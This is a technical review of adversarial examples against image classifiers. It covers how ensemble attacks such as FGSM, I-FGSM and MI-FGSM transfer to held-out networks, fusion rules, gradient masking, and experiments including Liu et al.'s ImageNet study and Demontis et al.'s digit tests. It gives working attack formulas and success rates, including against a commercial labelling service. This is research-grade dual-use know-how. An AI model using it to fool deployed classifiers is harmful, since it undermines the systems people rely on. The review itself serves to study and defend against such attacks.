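# Adversarial examples made on ensembles of image classifiers: how they transfer to other models, and when a complex loss surface stands in the way

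## What an ensemble attack optimises

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier assigns it to the wrong class. The alteration can be too faint for a person to notice and still often fool a neural network that recognised the original. Many adversarial examples also transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one network fools another with a different architecture or different training data. An attacker can therefore make an image on networks that are open to inspection and use it against a classifier whose inner workings are secret.

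Attackers and defenders both use ensembles, which are groups of models whose outputs are combined. Attackers make images against several networks at once, because an image that fools all of them is more likely to fool another. Defenders combine several networks into a single classifier, hoping that an image that fools some of them will not fool the whole. In both cases, the attacker has to search a function built from several networks. This function may be more complicated than a single network's, but whether that makes the search harder depends on what "complicated" means and on whether the attacker or the defender is using the ensemble.

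### The attacker's problem

For an image $x$ with true class $y$, a classifier's cross-entropy loss $J(x,y)$ is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to $y$. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, and 1.2 when it is 0.30. In an untargeted attack any wrong class will do, so the attacker looks for an altered image $x'$ that raises $J(x',y)$. In a targeted attack the attacker picks a wrong class $y^*$ in advance and looks for an $x'$ that lowers $J(x',y^*)$. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that the targeted problem is strictly harder. It can also be the more informative test, because on ImageNet, a photograph collection with a thousand classes, an untargeted attack may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another.

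The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ limits how much an attack can alter an image, usually by capping the largest change to any single pixel value ($\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$). *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than a hundred attacks, sets $\epsilon$ at 16/255, so no colour value moves by more than 16 levels on the 0–255 scale. Success rates measured under different budgets are not comparable, because a large enough change will defeat any classifier.

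An attacker makes adversarial examples using surrogate models, which are networks whose gradients the attacker can compute. A held-out model is one that was not used to make the examples. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that a given model misclassifies or, in a targeted attack, assigns to the chosen class. The rate on the surrogates measures how well the search for adversarial examples went, while only the rate on held-out models measures transfer.

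### One step, many steps, momentum

The oldest of the standard attacks takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the loss near $x$ by a linear approximation:

$$J(x+\delta,y) \approx J(x,y) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x J(x,y)$$

Each pixel value contributes its own change times its own partial derivative. Under a cap on the largest change, the best choice therefore moves every value by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

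$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y))$$

The approximation predicts that the loss rises by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute derivatives, which has 268,203 terms for a colour image 299 pixels on a side. Goodfellow and his co-authors explained adversarial examples in general as the result of many small changes adding up in this way. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the perturbation shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$, even though no input changes by more than $\epsilon$.

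Real networks are at most locally linear. A network of piecewise-linear units divides the space of images into regions and is exactly linear inside each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the linear explanation of adversarial examples, arguing that a clean image and its FGSM counterpart lie in different regions. If so, the gradient FGSM computes at the clean image is no longer accurate by the end of the step.

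The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, did this with what they named the basic iterative method, now better known as I-FGSM:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t,y))\}$$

The clipping operation returns any pixel value outside the budget or the valid colour range to the nearest permitted value. Kurakin and his co-authors moved each value by one colour level per step, and their rule for the number of steps gives 20 for a budget of 16 levels, four more than the minimum needed to reach the edge of the budget. For a targeted attack, the plus sign becomes a minus and $y^*$ replaces $y$.

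Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the same procedure started from a random point inside the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used random starts in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* so that repeated runs explore different parts of the permitted region.

Iteration has a cost of its own, at least on the diagnosis that Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, offered. A single large step underfits the surrogate, since the linear approximation fails over that distance. Many greedy small steps overfit it: they lead to a poor local maximum that belongs to this one network and means little to any other. Their answer, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total of past gradients and steps along the sign of the total:

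$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

Here $g_0$ is zero and $\alpha$ is $\epsilon$ divided by the number of steps, which keeps the image within budget without clipping. Raw gradients vary a good deal in size from step to step, so the method divides each one by the sum of its absolute derivatives to put them all on the same scale. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much weight old gradients keep. At $\mu = 0$ the method reduces to I-FGSM, and at $\mu = 0.5$ a gradient from three steps back keeps an eighth of its original weight. If the derivative for one pixel keeps changing sign, I-FGSM moves that pixel back and forth. In the running total these changes largely cancel, so a weaker but steadier trend can decide the direction.

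### Three ways to combine several models

All of these methods maximise a single loss, so an attacker with several surrogates must decide how to merge their losses. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) proposed the ensemble attack in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, and later work has interpreted it statistically. The attacker would like to maximise the expected loss over every classifier that might be given the image. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, treat the ensemble as a small sample from that class of models, much as a training set is a sample of the data a network will later be given.

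The fusion rule is the attacker's choice of where to do the averaging. Let model $k$ have loss $J_k$, probabilities $p_k$ and logits $l_k$ (the raw class scores, which the softmax function turns into probabilities), and let the weights $w_k$ be non-negative and sum to one. The rules are:

$$\text{losses:}\quad J = \sum_k w_k J_k(x,y)$$

$$\text{probabilities:}\quad J = -\log \sum_k w_k\, p_k(y \mid x)$$

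$$\text{logits:}\quad J = -\log\, \operatorname{softmax}\Big(\sum_k w_k\, l_k(x)\Big)_y$$

Researchers disagree about which method came from Liu's group. Dong and colleagues credit the group with averaging probabilities, as do Wang and colleagues, but Chen and colleagues credit the same paper with averaging losses.

The rules are identical for a single model but can behave very differently for two models that disagree. For example, an untargeted attack on two equally weighted binary classifiers might reach a point where model A still gives the true class a probability of 0.99, while model B gives it 0.30 and is already wrong. In a binary classifier, this probability is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the true class's logit minus the other's, so $z$ is 4.60 for A and −0.85 for B. The derivative of the fused loss with respect to each model's $z$ shows how much weight that model gets in the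 next step.

| What the attacker averages | Fused loss | Size of derivative, model A (0.99) | Size of derivative, model B (0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | 0.61 | 0.005 | 0.35 |
| Probabilities | 0.44 | 0.008 | 0.16 |
| Logits | 0.14 | 0.067 | 0.067 |

With averaged losses, the derivative is $(1-p_k)/2$, which nearly vanishes for the confident model, A, so the attack weights B seventy times as heavily. With averaged probabilities, the derivative is $p_k(1-p_k)/2$ divided by the mean probability of 0.645, and the ratio is still about twenty to one. Both rules therefore act mostly on B, the model that is already fooled. Averaging logits gives a fused $z$ of 1.87 and a fused probability of 0.87, so the derivative is $(1-0.87)/2$ for both models.

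The step in image space is a sum in which each model's derivative multiplies that model's gradient $\nabla_x z_k$, so a model whose logit responds more steeply to the pixels has more influence even when the derivatives are equal. Taking the sign of the gradient, or normalising it as MI-FGSM does, cannot correct this imbalance because both operations come after the models' contributions have been added.

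The imbalance also depends on the loss. For untargeted attacks, Liu and colleagues maximised $\log(1-p)$ instead of cross-entropy. Averaging that loss over the same two models yields derivatives of 0.495 for A and 0.15 for B, which puts more pressure on A, where it is needed. The weakness in the first row of the table therefore comes from using averaged cross-entropy in an untargeted attack, not from averaging losses in general.

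### What makes a loss surface complex

Here, the loss surface is the loss as a function of the image, with the network weights fixed. It differs from the loss surface in training, where the data are fixed and the weights vary. An ensemble has no single loss surface until the attacker chooses a fusion rule. In the table, the same image has three different loss values, depending on the rule.

People who call such a surface complex may have any of several properties in mind, and each affects an attack differently.

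A single model's loss surface is **rough** when its input gradient changes so rapidly that the gradient at one point predicts little about the loss a step away. FGSM is the first attack to fail on a rough surface, and I-FGSM does worse there when its steps are too long. A rough surface may have many local maxima, but these alone do not make the search hard. Mądry and colleagues argue that for single networks the maxima within the budget lie far apart but reach similar losses. If so, it hardly matters which one a run finds when attacking that network. It could matter a great deal for transfer, because two maxima with equal loss on the surrogate may have different losses on another network. Some later attacks therefore look for flat regions, where the loss changes little when the image shifts slightly.

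**Gradient conflict** arises only between models, when the direction that raises one model's loss at an image differs from the direction that raises another's. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 for full agreement, 0 for perpendicular gradients and −1 for exact opposition. Between two models, a small step can raise both losses unless the gradients are exactly opposite or one of them is zero. More often, conflict slows the rise in the losses or lets one model's loss rise at the expense of the other's. Suppose an image had only two pixel values, and the gradients were $(3,1)$ for one model and $(-1,2)$ for the other. Their dot product is −1, so they partly oppose each other. Their average is $(1, 1.5)$, so a small sign step raises both pixel values. To first order, this raises the first model's loss by four units and the second's by one.

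Adding models does not necessarily make the loss surface rougher. When the attacker averages losses, the fused gradient is the average of the members' gradients, so by the triangle inequality it cannot change faster from one image to the next than the members' gradients do on average. If the members' fluctuations are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the fused surface is smoother than the members' surfaces. However, opposed gradients also cancel, which shortens the fused gradient, so a given change turns its direction further. The inequality does not carry over directly to averaged probabilities and logits, because those rules multiply each member's gradient by a factor that also varies with the image, but there is still no general argument that more models must make the surface rougher.

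**Gradient masking** occurs when a model appears robust because its gradients fail to lead the attack to adversarial examples that exist nearby. Athalye and colleagues describe several causes. An operation without a usable derivative, or a numerical instability, leaves the gradient missing or wrong. Randomness inside the classifier makes any single gradient a poor estimate. Very deep chains of computation make gradients vanish or explode. None of these causes requires a rugged loss surface. If a model gives the true class a probability that rounds to 1 in floating-point arithmetic, the gradient can be exactly zero, and the surface then appears flat at that input.

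Masking leaves traces, and the same authors list them:

- a one-step attack does better than an iterative one;
- an attack without access to the gradients does better than one with it;
- random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed;
- a larger budget brings no more success;
- success stays below 100% even with no limit on the change.

None of these results could occur if the gradient attack were working properly. They acknowledge that the list may not catch every case, so passing every check is weaker evidence that the attack works than failing one is that it doesn't.

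### The ensemble as source and the ensemble as target

In an ensemble attack, the attacker chooses the member models (the surrogates) and the rule for fusing them, and computes every gradient on them, but the attack is judged on a held-out model. It can fail in two ways. It may stop short of the highest ensemble loss attainable within the budget, and this shortfall is called the optimisation gap. Roughness in the loss surface and conflict between the surrogates widen this gap. The attack may also reach a high loss on the surrogates that does not carry over to other models. The generalisation gap is the difference between an example's average loss on the surrogates and its expected loss on the wider class of models. A better optimiser narrows the optimisation gap but may leave the generalisation gap unchanged or widen it, which is essentially Dong's criticism of I-FGSM.

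When the ensemble is the target, the defender has chosen its members and how to combine them, and the attacker succeeds if the combined prediction is wrong. This goal differs from making examples that transfer, as models A and B show. If a defender deploys them with averaged probabilities, the true class gets 0.645 and the ensemble is still correct. An attacker can ignore A and push B's probability for the true class below 0.01, which brings the average under one half. The ensemble is then wrong, although A's probability for the true class hasn't changed. The resulting example is unlikely to transfer to other models because it exploits a weakness in B alone.

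The two roles can also occur in one experiment, when an attacker makes examples on one ensemble and submits them to another. A low success rate against the target ensemble may mean that no adversarial example exists within the budget, as the defender hopes, or that examples exist and the search missed them. Telling these apart takes an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. For ensembles whose output depends on a random draw among the members, *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) recommends expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many random draws before each step. An attacker who uses the gradient from a single draw is attacking only the member drawn, and a different member may be used for the next prediction.

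## Five ImageNet networks with one held out

Liu and colleagues introduced the ensemble attack in an experiment presented at the ICLR conference in 2017. They took five networks trained on ImageNet, made adversarial examples on four of them and tested the examples on the fifth, holding out each network in turn. Three of the five were ResNets, with 50, 101 and 152 layers, whose skip connections carry a layer's input past it unchanged. The other two, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, have no skip connections and differ from each other in design. Each network classified between 68% and 75% of ImageNet's validation images correctly.

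The test set had 100 validation images that all five networks classified correctly. For each image, the experimenters picked by hand a target label far in meaning from the true one. With only 100 images, a measured rate of 40% has a sampling error of about ten percentage points either way, so small differences between networks could be due to chance.

The main attack ran 100 steps of Adam, an optimiser that scales each update by running averages of past gradients. It had no fixed perturbation budget. Liu's group instead controlled how far the image moved through the size of the steps, and reported the result as a root-mean-square deviation:

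$$\text{RMSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x'_i - x_i)^2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pixel values, each on the 0–255 scale. For an ensemble, the group computed a separate Adam update for each surrogate and added the four updates. Since Adam rescales each model's gradient before the addition, a network with unusually large gradients should be less likely to dominate the sum, whatever the fusion rule.

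They compared this iterative attack with two one-step attacks, FGSM and a variant called the fast gradient method, which moves along the gradient instead of its sign.

### What transferred

Untargeted examples made on a single network rarely transferred unless the distortion was large. At an RMSD between 1.2 and 1.6, they always fooled the network they were made on, but the other networks classified 84% to 100% of them correctly. At an RMSD of about 23, accuracy on the other networks fell to between 5% and 39%.

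The ensemble attack was more effective with less distortion. At an RMSD of about 17, the held-out network classified between 0% and 6% of the images correctly. Gaussian noise with an RMSD of 19 left the five networks with accuracies of 78% to 90%, so random noise cannot account for the drop.

Some of the improvement comes from avoiding a bad choice of surrogate. Examples made on GoogLeNet alone left ResNet-152 with 39% accuracy, while examples made on VGG-16 alone left GoogLeNet with 5%. The four-network ensemble also left GoogLeNet with 5%, but with a smaller distortion. The published claim that single-network attacks always left at least 12% correct does not match the paper's own table. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, slightly overstated the result as five substitute models and a 100% chance of fooling the target. The attack used four surrogates and fooled the target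 94% to 100% of the time.

The targeted results were the main novelty. The table gives attack success rates on each held-out network, so 100% in the first column means 0% accuracy.

| Held-out model | Untargeted, iterative ensemble | Untargeted, fast gradient ensemble | Targeted, best single surrogate (iterative) | Targeted, iterative ensemble | Targeted, fast gradient ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
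| ResNet-152 | 100% | 77% | 5% | 38% | 1% |
| ResNet-101 | 99% | 81% | 2% | 43% | 1% |
| ResNet-50 | 98% | 81% | 2% | 46% | 0% |
| VGG-16 | 94% | 77% | 2% | 24% | 1% |
| GoogLeNet | 95% | 81% | 1% | 11% | 0% |
| Approximate RMSD | 17 | 17 | 31 | 30 | 31 |

The third and fourth columns can be compared fairly because their distortions are nearly equal. Adversarial examples made on a single surrogate got another network to predict the chosen label at most 5% of the time, and raising the RMSD from 23 to 31 barely helped. Examples made on four surrogates together succeeded 11% to 46% of the time.

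Targeted one-step attacks gained nothing from the ensemble. They had little to transfer, because the targeted fast gradient attack reached the chosen label on its own surrogate no more than 1% of the time. It is unclear whether the ensemble helped untargeted one-step attacks. On held-out networks, the ensemble attacks succeeded about as often as single-network attacks or somewhat less often, but they also used less distortion (an RMSD of 17 rather than 23), and there was no run at matched distortion.

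The iterative targeted attack did not fully succeed on its surrogates either. A single network assigned the target label to at least 97% of the examples made on it, but within an ensemble the rate for individual surrogates ranged from 63% to 99%. This optimisation gap does not seem to explain the low transfer, because transfer was worst when the attack fitted its surrogates best. With GoogLeNet held out, the success rate averaged 90% across the three ResNets and VGG-16, and transfer was 11%. With VGG-16 held out, the surrogate average was at its lowest, 71%, but transfer was 24%. Similar surrogates may be easy to fool together, yet the resulting examples may still transfer poorly to a different network.

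### Why a chosen label is harder to transfer

To look for an explanation in the geometry of the five networks, Liu's group first measured the cosine between the input gradients of each pair. Averaged over the 100 images, the cosines ranged from 0.01 to 0.04, and the group described the gradients as almost orthogonal.

That is correct, but cosines this small can still matter. Two random directions in a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels typically have a cosine within about 0.003 of zero, so the networks' gradients agreed more than they would by chance. Real gradients concentrate on parts of the image, which makes chance agreement somewhat larger. If the loss were linear and two networks' gradients had a cosine of 0.02, a distortion of 23 along one gradient would include a distortion of about 0.5 along the other. Direct attacks fooled a network at distortions of 1.2 to 1.6. This rough comparison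 suggests why transfer from one surrogate took such large distortions, though no network is linear over that distance.

The group also suggested, as one reason why one-step ensemble attacks are weak, that the ensemble's gradient is almost orthogonal to every member's. For four networks the arithmetic does not support this. Four perpendicular vectors of length 1 add up to a vector of length 2, whose cosine with each of them is 0.5, far from the 0 of orthogonal vectors. To first order, a step along the combined gradient therefore raises each network's loss half as much as a step of the same length along that network's own gradient. The explanation works better if one network's gradient is much longer than the others and dominates the sum. The untargeted fast gradient results are weak evidence of this, since VGG-16's accuracy was only 1% to 2% whenever it was a surrogate, while the other surrogates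 kept 6% to 15%.

By the same calculation, if the gradients of the four surrogates each have a cosine of 0.02 with the held-out network's gradient, their combined gradient has a cosine of about 0.04 with it. On average, the gradients of Liu's networks did not point in opposing directions.

Raw gradients may also understate the agreement between networks. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) averaged the gradient over random samples around each image and found that the cosine similarity between the source and target networks' averaged gradients rose steadily with the number of samples. This suggests that part of the near-orthogonality comes from local fluctuations in each network's loss surface.

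Gradients describe only the immediate neighbourhood of an image, so Liu's group also mapped which labels the networks assigned further away. They took a photograph of an anemone fish and drew a plane through it, with VGG-16's gradient as one axis and a random perpendicular direction as the other. Each point on the plane is an altered version of the photograph. Each of the five networks gave the correct label only near the original photograph, and the boundaries of these correct regions lined up well. An untargeted attack only has to move the image out of the correct region, and a change that does this for one network usually does it for the others.

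The region of images that VGG-16 classified correctly had a small hole, which the other networks' regions lacked. Only VGG-16 misclassifies images in that hole, which fits the finding that examples with very small distortions rarely transfer.

A targeted attack must make a network assign a chosen label, but no network assigned more than 21 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels anywhere on the plane. For the remaining labels, the plane contains no targeted examples. A one-step attack searches only a single line, so it will usually miss the chosen label however large the step.

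When an example made on VGG-16 fooled two networks, they usually gave it different wrong labels. They gave the same wrong label in 13% to 40% of cases, depending on the pair, which is still far more often than would happen by chance with 999 wrong labels.

In a second plane, one axis ran from the fish photograph to a targeted example made on the four networks other than ResNet-101. The regions where these four surrogates assigned the target label overlapped and had nearly the same centre. ResNet-101 also had a target region there, but it was much smaller. Optimising on four networks seems to move the image towards places where their target regions overlap, and a fifth network is more likely to have its own target region there than at a point chosen to suit one network. This is a plausible explanation of the targeted results, but the published planes show only two of some 150,000 dimensions,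 around a single photograph.

### Close relatives and large distortions

When a ResNet was held out, two of the four surrogates were also ResNets, but VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no surrogate from their own architecture family. Targeted attacks succeeded 38% to 46% of the time on the ResNets, 24% on VGG-16 and 11% on GoogLeNet, as one would expect if having surrogates with a similar architecture helped.

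In untargeted attacks, it made little difference whether the two networks belonged to the same family. ResNet-50's accuracy was 17% on examples made on VGG-16, 18% on those made on ResNet-152 and 21% on those made on ResNet-101. Targeted examples made on a single network transferred better between ResNets. The chosen label was among the other network's top five labels 5% to 11% of the time between two ResNets, and 1% to 5% of the time for every other pair. Two ResNets also gave the same wrong label more often than other pairs did.

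Still, GoogLeNet may have been a harder target, and Liu's design cannot rule this out because every ensemble in it contained at least two ResNets. Later results help to separate the two explanations. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (Naseer and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that trains a separate network to produce the perturbations, and Chen and colleagues reported its success rates with different surrogates. With four VGG networks as surrogates, it succeeded on 97% of images against a close variant of VGG-19 and on at most 72% against networks from other families. With four DenseNets, it succeeded on 77% against the same VGG variant and on 82% to 89% against three ResNets. The VGG variant's own robustness cannot explain why it was the easiest target for one ensemble and the hardest for the other, so the choice of surrogates must matter. Naseer's group also found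 better targeted transfer between ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 than from either to VGG-19, and pointed to the skip connections that ResNets and DenseNets share.

This is not a reason to discard Liu's ResNet figures, but they measure transfer to a closely related network. The 11% and 24% are the better guide to how well the examples transfer to an unfamiliar architecture.

The distortions were large by later standards. The usual cap of 16 levels per pixel value limits an image's RMSD to 16. Even the untargeted ensemble examples exceeded that limit, and the targeted ones had nearly twice that RMSD. The success rates therefore cannot be compared directly with modern ones. The large distortions do not undermine the comparison between one surrogate and four, which Liu's group made at similar distortions in the targeted case.

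The old finding that targeted examples almost never transfer from a single network also no longer holds. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) reports that a plain cross-entropy attack on ResNet-50 made DenseNet-121 predict the chosen label in 44.9% of cases and VGG-16 in 30.5%, but Inception-v3, a descendant of GoogLeNet, in only 3.9%. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, an attack that transforms the image before computing each gradient reached 80.5% on VGG-16, using ResNet-50 alone and staying within the 16-level cap. Plain ensembles have since been tested on models that are harder to fool. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), a plain ensemble of four surrogates succeeded on 78% to 79% of images against two convolutional networks, but on only 30% to 34% against two vision transformers.

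Liu's group also tried their examples on Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model and training data they did not know. Most of the untargeted examples fooled it. Clarifai returned labels close in meaning to the target for 18% of the targeted examples made on an ensemble, and for 2% of those made on VGG-16. The group judged closeness themselves, and the ensemble images were more distorted (an RMSD of 31 against 24). *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a larger study of commercial cloud classifiers, also found that targeted attacks were weaker than untargeted ones, and that no surrogate architecture was clearly best.

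### A medical-imaging comparison from 2026

The advantage of ensembles also seems to hold for medical images. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) ran seven untargeted attacks on four image collections, using four convolutional networks and three vision transformers. On models other than the named surrogate, the six individual attacks averaged between 80.5% and 81.4%, and the ensemble attack averaged 92.3%.

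But these models do not appear to have been held out. The ensemble attack combined gradients from all the surrogates in an architectural family, and the experimenters then tested its examples on models of that same family. Every convolutional network and every transformer served as a surrogate, so, as described, each supposedly unknown target was among the models used to make the examples tested on it.

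The published averages fit this reading. The ensemble attack succeeded 93.4% of the time when the target was the named surrogate and 92.3% when it was another model, and Curl and colleagues took the small gap as a sign of good transfer. But if every model in a family contributes to every example, it makes no difference which one is called the surrogate, and the gap can come only from the mix of models in the two averages. Transformers make up three of the seven pairings where surrogate and target are the same, and six of the eighteen where they differ. Success rates of 100% on transformers and about 88.5% on convolutional networks would reproduce both averages. This does not prove that the attack used the target's gradients, but the gap is not evidence against it.

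All of the study's success rates have a more basic problem, which is that the networks were trained on ImageNet but not on the medical images. A network that has never learned to tell one skin lesion from another will usually get the label wrong without any attack. Three of the collections have five, seven and nine classes, for which random guessing gives error rates of 80%, 86% and 89%. The study counts any misclassified image as a success and doesn't report accuracy on unaltered images for comparison.

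The perturbation budget had little effect on attack success, which strengthens this suspicion. As the budget rose from 2/255 to 32/255, the success rate against other convolutional networks stayed between 75.5% and 79.0%. Curl's group concluded that attack success has little to do with the size of the perturbation. A simpler explanation is that the networks were already wrong about most of the images. A usable test would require fine-tuning the networks, counting only images that they classify correctly before the attack, and leaving the target out of the ensemble, as Liu's group did in 2016.

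## How roughness in a single surrogate limits transfer

Liu's group combined networks whose input gradients were barely aligned, and noise in each network's gradient may have caused part of that misalignment. A gradient can be exact for one network and still contain little that applies to another. An attack on a single surrogate involves no conflict between networks' gradients, so it is the best way to isolate the effect of roughness.

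### Three factors behind transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much of an attack should survive the move from surrogate to target if both loss surfaces were linear near the image. Let $\hat J$ be the surrogate's loss and $J$ the target's, and let $\epsilon$ cap the Euclidean length of the change. The attacker can compute only the surrogate's gradient, and moves the full distance along it:

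$$\hat\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x \hat J}{\|\nabla_x \hat J\|_2}$$

The target's loss then rises by

$$\hat\delta \cdot \nabla_x J = \epsilon\, S\, R, \qquad S = \|\nabla_x J\|_2, \qquad R = \frac{\nabla_x \hat J \cdot \nabla_x J}{\|\nabla_x \hat J\|_2\,\|\nabla_x J\|_2}$$

$S$ is the size of the target's gradient and measures the target's vulnerability, because a direct attack would raise the loss by $\epsilon S$. $R$ is the cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients, and gives the fraction of that rise achieved by the transferred attack. At $R = 0.14$, a transferred attack needs about seven times the distortion of a direct one to raise the loss equally.

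Doubling all of a classifier's outputs doubles its gradients without changing its predictions, so a large $S$ does not necessarily mean the classifier is easy to fool. Demontis's group therefore compared $S$ only between models trained with the same learning algorithm. In their experiments, a logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the easiest to fool.

Their third factor is the variability of the surrogate's loss surface:

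$$V(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_D[\hat J(x,y)^2] - \big(\mathbb{E}_D[\hat J(x,y)]\big)^2$$

The expectation is over training sets $D$ from the same source. $V$ does not appear in the linear formula, and the argument that it affects transfer is more informal. If retraining the surrogate on fresh data would shift the maxima of its loss, a maximum found on one version is unlikely to be a maximum for the target. $V$ describes how the loss at one image changes across trained models, so it differs from roughness, which describes how a single model's gradient changes across images.

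### Handwritten eights and nines

The image experiment used 784-pixel images of handwritten 8s and 9s. Demontis's group trained each target on 5,900 digits and each surrogate on 5,900 others, attacked 1,000 test digits, and repeated the experiment ten times. For each learning algorithm, they trained a complex version and a simple one. The two differed in regularisation, the penalty that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, and had similar accuracy on unaltered digits.

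The table shows the share of altered digits that three kinds of classifier got wrong at $\epsilon = 2$, the distortion from turning four black pixels white. A linear support vector machine (SVM) separates the classes with a flat boundary, and an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel can use a curved one. The neural networks had two hidden layers of 50 units. Without an attack, each of these classifiers misclassified 1% to 3% of digits.

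| Attack | Linear SVM | RBF SVM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, on complex target | 100% | 81% | 90% |
| Direct, on simple target | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Complex surrogate to complex target | 27% | 48% | 60% |
| Complex surrogate to simple target | 11% | 38% | 46% |
| Simple surrogate to complex target | 80% | 58% | 67% |
| Simple surrogate to simple target | 70% | 53% | 58% |

The complex targets were easier to fool than the simple ones in every comparison here, whether the attack was direct or transferred. But the complex models were worse surrogates, even against other complex models. Attacks on a complex linear SVM succeeded 27% of the time when the surrogate was another complex linear SVM and 80% of the time when it was a simple one.

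The gradients show why. Two complex linear SVMs, trained on different digits, had gradients with a cosine of only 0.14. Between a simple one and a complex one the cosine was 0.32, and between two simple ones it was 0.88. Across all pairs of surrogate and target, the cosine correlated at 0.91 with the error under transfer divided by the error under direct attack. (A correlation of 0.99 between the cosine and the similarity of the two perturbations is less impressive, since the perturbations come from the gradients in the first place.)

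Demontis and colleagues attribute the weakness of complex surrogates partly to irregular loss surfaces, on which an attack stops at a nearby local maximum that has little effect on the target. Roughness cannot explain their results for linear SVMs. Their attack maximised $-yf(x)$, where $f$ is the classifier's output and $y$ is 1 or −1, and for a linear $f$ this function has the same gradient everywhere, so its surface has no roughness. Weakly regularised SVMs were weak surrogates because their weights depend heavily on the particular digits used to train them, and $V$ measures that kind of instability.

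Simplifying the surrogate had a smaller effect on the models whose loss surfaces could be rough than on the linear SVM. Replacing a complex surrogate with a simple one raised the average error across all twelve targets from 22% to 69% for linear SVMs, but only from 57% to 68% for RBF SVMs and from 56% to 66% for neural networks. For neural networks trained on a fifth of the surrogate data, the gain was only three points. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for using stable surrogates, but much weaker evidence that roughness is what hurts transfer.

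One of the target types, the random forest, was itself an ensemble, here of 30 decision trees. A forest's output changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient to attack directly, but this did not protect it from transferred examples. At $\epsilon = 1$, examples from every surrogate left the forests with 43% to 54% error, while the neural networks' error never exceeded 14%. Demontis's group found that some trees tested whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack had moved one such pixel from 0 to 0.028. However, with two classes, a forest that gave the same answer for every altered digit would also be wrong about half the time, and random noise might have done as much damage. The forests were far more robust as Android malware detectors, where the attack could change only a few features.

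### Averaging the gradient over noisy copies

*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* starts from the premise that two accurate networks must place their class boundaries in roughly similar positions, so over long distances their losses should rise in similar directions. Each network's loss also has small ripples of its own on top of this shared trend, which are roughness in the strict sense. These ripples can determine the direction of the gradient even though they hardly change the loss, because a ripple of height $a$ and wavelength $\lambda$ has a slope of up to $2\pi a/\lambda$. With a height of 0.01 and a wavelength of 0.1, the slope reaches 0.63, about six times that of a trend that raises the loss by 1 over a distance of 10.

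The remedy is to average the gradient over $m$ noisy copies of the current image:

$$G_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_x J(x_t + \xi_i,\, y), \qquad \xi_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

$G_t$ replaces the single gradient in each I-FGSM step. Each pixel value in each copy gets independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average approximates the gradient of a blurred loss surface, on which ripples much shorter than the noise largely cancel. For example, suppose the fluctuating part of a gradient has 24 times the squared length of the shared part and is independent from copy to copy. A single gradient would then have a cosine of 0.2 with the shared direction. Averaging the gradients from 20 copies would raise the cosine to about 0.67, and averaging 100 would raise it to about 0.9.

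Wu and Zhu (2020), in *Towards Understanding and Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, a later version of the same study, found that the benefit levelled off after about 30 copies. The best $\sigma$ was about 15 colour levels, because less noise left the ripples in place and more noise also blurred the trend. Most of their attacks were also limited to changes of 15 levels, so the best $\sigma$ was about as large as the maximum permitted change.

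To check that the averaged gradient was the part that transfers, the group split the gradient of a ResNet-34 into its average over 1,000 copies and the remainder. A small move in either direction fooled the ResNet. A small move along the average also fooled a DenseNet-121, but even a large move along the remainder did not change its prediction. The published plot covers one photograph, though Wu and Zhu reported consistent results for other models.

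The main comparison is fair because both attacks computed 100 gradients per image. Plain I-FGSM took 100 steps, and the averaged attack took five steps with 20 copies at each step. Each experiment used 5,000 test images that all the networks classified correctly.

| Surrogate and held-out model | I-FGSM | Averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-152 | 50.1% | 80.6% |
| DenseNet-121 to VGG-13 | 62.2% | 82.2% |
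| VGG-13 to DenseNet-121 | 24.1% | 49.2% |
| VGG-13 to ResNet-152 | 14.3% | 33.5% |
| VGG-13 to VGG-19 | 90.6% | 96.4% |

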